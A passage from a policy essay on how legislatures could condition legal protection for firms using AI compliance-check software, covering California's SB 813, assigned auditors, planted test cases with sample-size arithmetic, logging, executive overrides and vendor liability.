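In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Companies using the developer's system would no longer be covered. By July 2026, the bill had changed again. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an amendment made the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts already treat such evidence in roughly this way.

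The legislature approved the bill at the end of August, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026), and it became law on September 9. The official digest of the final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions no protection from liability. According to the digest, the law requires a state agency to begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Certified firms would apparently get nothing beyond the certificate, whereas the proposal about eighteen months earlier had offered them immunity.

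Some newer bills require outside audits instead of rewarding companies that volunteer for them. The Assembly committee describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The legislature had passed it, and the governor had signaled he would sign it. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Ohio is considering a proposal that also uses verification organizations.

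### Who chooses and pays for the check

A legislature that wanted to protect firms using approved AI checks could start by requiring a check that the firm neither chooses nor pays for directly. The best reason to do so is the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors who were assigned to firms and paid from a central pool gave far fewer false passes. A regulator could charge every firm in an industry a fee, buy several products and assign them at random. Vendors could still compete on price and accuracy, but they would be selling to the regulator. In a policy proposal that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic also suggests pooled or government funding for those who evaluate AI developers.

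However, an assigned product may suit the firm badly. Connecting new software to a bank's payment systems can take months, and a regulator that chooses a poor product will impose it on a whole industry. A less disruptive version would let each firm keep its own software for daily use and have an assigned product recheck a random sample of the cases that software passed. A legislature could at least copy the 2004 rule on tax opinions and deny protection when the vendor's fee depends on the result.

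### How many test cases it takes

Protection could also depend on hidden tests. The regulator would plant proposals it knows are unlawful among the firm's real ones and count how many the check approves. If the check misses 10 percent of violations, the chance that it catches all of *n* planted cases is 0.9^*n*, which first falls below 5 percent at 29 cases. With 29 planted cases, the regulator would therefore have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

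Flaws in a more accurate check take longer to find. If the check misses 1 percent of violations, the regulator needs 299 cases for the same 95 percent chance. The number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate.

O'Keefe and Frazier's sample statute allows a miss rate of up to 1 percent, so a regulator might plant 299 violations and approve only software that catches them all. This would stop most products that exceed the limit, but it would also reject many that meet it. Software that misses 0.5 percent of violations, for example, has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 299.

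A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer. With 1,000 cases and up to four misses allowed, a product that misses 1 percent of cases would pass only about 3 percent of the time, while one that misses 0.2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. The regulator should also include lawful proposals, or software that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent and resemble real violations. Twenty-nine versions of the same bribe should count as closer to one case than to 29. Staff who want approval will also polish their wording, so some planted cases should be equally polished.

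Keeping the regulator's test cases secret matters because people can prepare for a test they have seen. O'Keefe and Frazier mention an extreme version, in which someone uses an automated test for dangerous AI models as a training signal to build one. A vendor could similarly train its product to catch the regulator's cases and little else.

If a skilled lawyer charges $200 an hour and spends five hours writing each case, 299 cases cost about $300,000, or about $60 for each of a vendor's 5,000 customers. The regulator must also replace cases as they leak. Testing the vendor's product isn't enough, because a customer can keep transactions out of it, as TD Bank did. The regulator also needs to plant some cases where each firm's staff normally enter proposals. Someone at the firm must know about these cases so that it doesn't ship goods for a fictitious order.

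### Logs, refusal rates and overrides

A firm should get protection for an action only if it kept a record of the facts staff entered, the software version, every earlier attempt and every override. Otherwise a plan that failed three times before passing would look the same as one that passed immediately. Colorado's new act requires companies to keep compliance records for three years. These may include version numbers and change logs, but the act doesn't explicitly require a record of every query.

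Storing logs is cheap, but they can expose trade secrets and personal data, and opponents can use them in court. O'Keefe and Frazier describe a partial solution for AI systems that regulators run themselves. The system could store a business's questions securely, and no human regulator would read them unless they became relevant to a later dispute. Logs also miss anything staff first tried out on a public chatbot.

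Publishing how often each product refuses proposals would help outsiders notice if vendors were becoming more lenient. A fall from 6 to 2 percent over two years, for example, would deserve an explanation. Refusal rates can mislead, so they are most useful alongside the results of planted cases, which show whether a product that refuses less also misses more violations. Publishing the figures by vendor rather than by firm would reduce the risk of exposing a firm's business plans.

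Another condition would withdraw protection when senior staff override the check. Judges similarly normally deny sentencing credit when senior executives took part in an offense. Withdrawing protection only for the action an executive released would have little effect, because that action never passed the check. A stronger rule would suspend the firm's protection for everything it did that year if executives repeatedly released actions that proved unlawful. The rule should also treat it as an override when executives raise thresholds or switch off parts of the software, because these changes can release thousands of transactions without a recorded override.

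Executives might respond by asking junior employees to override the checks for them, so the log would have to record who asked for each override as well as who entered it. The stronger rule could also make executives afraid to correct false alarms, so it should not apply to overrides that turn out to be right.

### Making the vendor pay for false passes

Making vendors liable for some of the harm from false passes would counteract the pressure on them to be lenient.

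Suppose a customer pays a vendor $40,000 a year for a check that lets through one unlawful action a year. Each such action has a 20 percent chance of leading to a $1 million penalty. If the vendor had to pay the whole penalty, its expected cost would be $200,000 a year, five times its fee, and it would have to raise its price or leave the market. If it had to pay a tenth, its expected cost would be $20,000. Halving its false passes would then save it $10,000 a year per customer, or $50 million across 5,000 customers.

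Colorado's new act does something similar for discrimination claims. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the company using the system, and contracts that make one party bear liability for the other's conduct are generally void. A developer is liable only if the company used the system as intended. The act lets both sides buy insurance, which could weaken the incentive to be careful unless insurers charge careless vendors more.

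Vendor liability also has drawbacks. Vendors may protect themselves by refusing lawful proposals, and small vendors may be unable to pay a large claim. Vendors will also argue that the customer entered the wrong facts, which is another reason to keep full logs. The vendor's payment should add to what the firm owes, or at least not replace it, because a firm that can pass the whole bill to its vendor has little reason to use the software carefully.

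### Would strict conditions drive firms away?

One objection is that many firms may decide the protection isn't worth having if it requires assigned software, planted cases and complete logs. Some might stop using checks, or use them without keeping records, and the law would then have made compliance worse.

Whether that would happen depends on how many firms leave and how effective the lax checks would have been. Suppose 100 firms commit ten violations each. Under strict conditions, 30 firms adopt a check that prevents half their violations, and the total falls from 1,000 to 850. Under lax conditions, 80 firms adopt one that prevents a tenth, and the total falls to 920. But if the lax check prevented a quarter, the total would fall to 800, and the objection would be right. In this example, lax conditions do better if the check prevents more than about 19 percent of adopters' violations,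 assuming that the protection itself doesn't encourage new ones.

A firm that turns down the protection can still use the software, but it keeps the liability it already had. The public loses little if a firm that wanted the check mainly for cover drops out, but it loses more if a small, honest firm does so because it can't afford the tests. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidies for smaller AI developers that must use an expensive evaluation tool, and similar subsidies could work here.

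The more serious worry is that a firm without protection may prefer to keep no log, because overridden warnings look so bad in court. A legislature could require records whether or not a firm seeks protection, as Colorado does for automated decisions. But staff who fear a log can ask their questions where no log is kept, and a duty to keep records won't reveal those conversations if nobody knows they took place.

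The law could also make it less risky for firms to keep honest records. Texas's defense for violations that companies discover themselves does this, and so do periods for fixing violations. Colorado's act sensibly limits that leniency by letting the attorney general deny the 60-day period for fixing violations to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A similar rule for compliance software would protect a firm whose log shows that it found a false pass and promptly corrected it, but not one whose log shows that it ignored the same warning every month.

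Regulators could also set stricter conditions for larger rewards. A firm that keeps full logs might get fewer routine inspections, while only a firm with an assigned check and good results on planted cases would get a presumption of compliance. This would give small firms an affordable way to start. It would also let regulators find out how well the software works before making promises that would be hard to withdraw.
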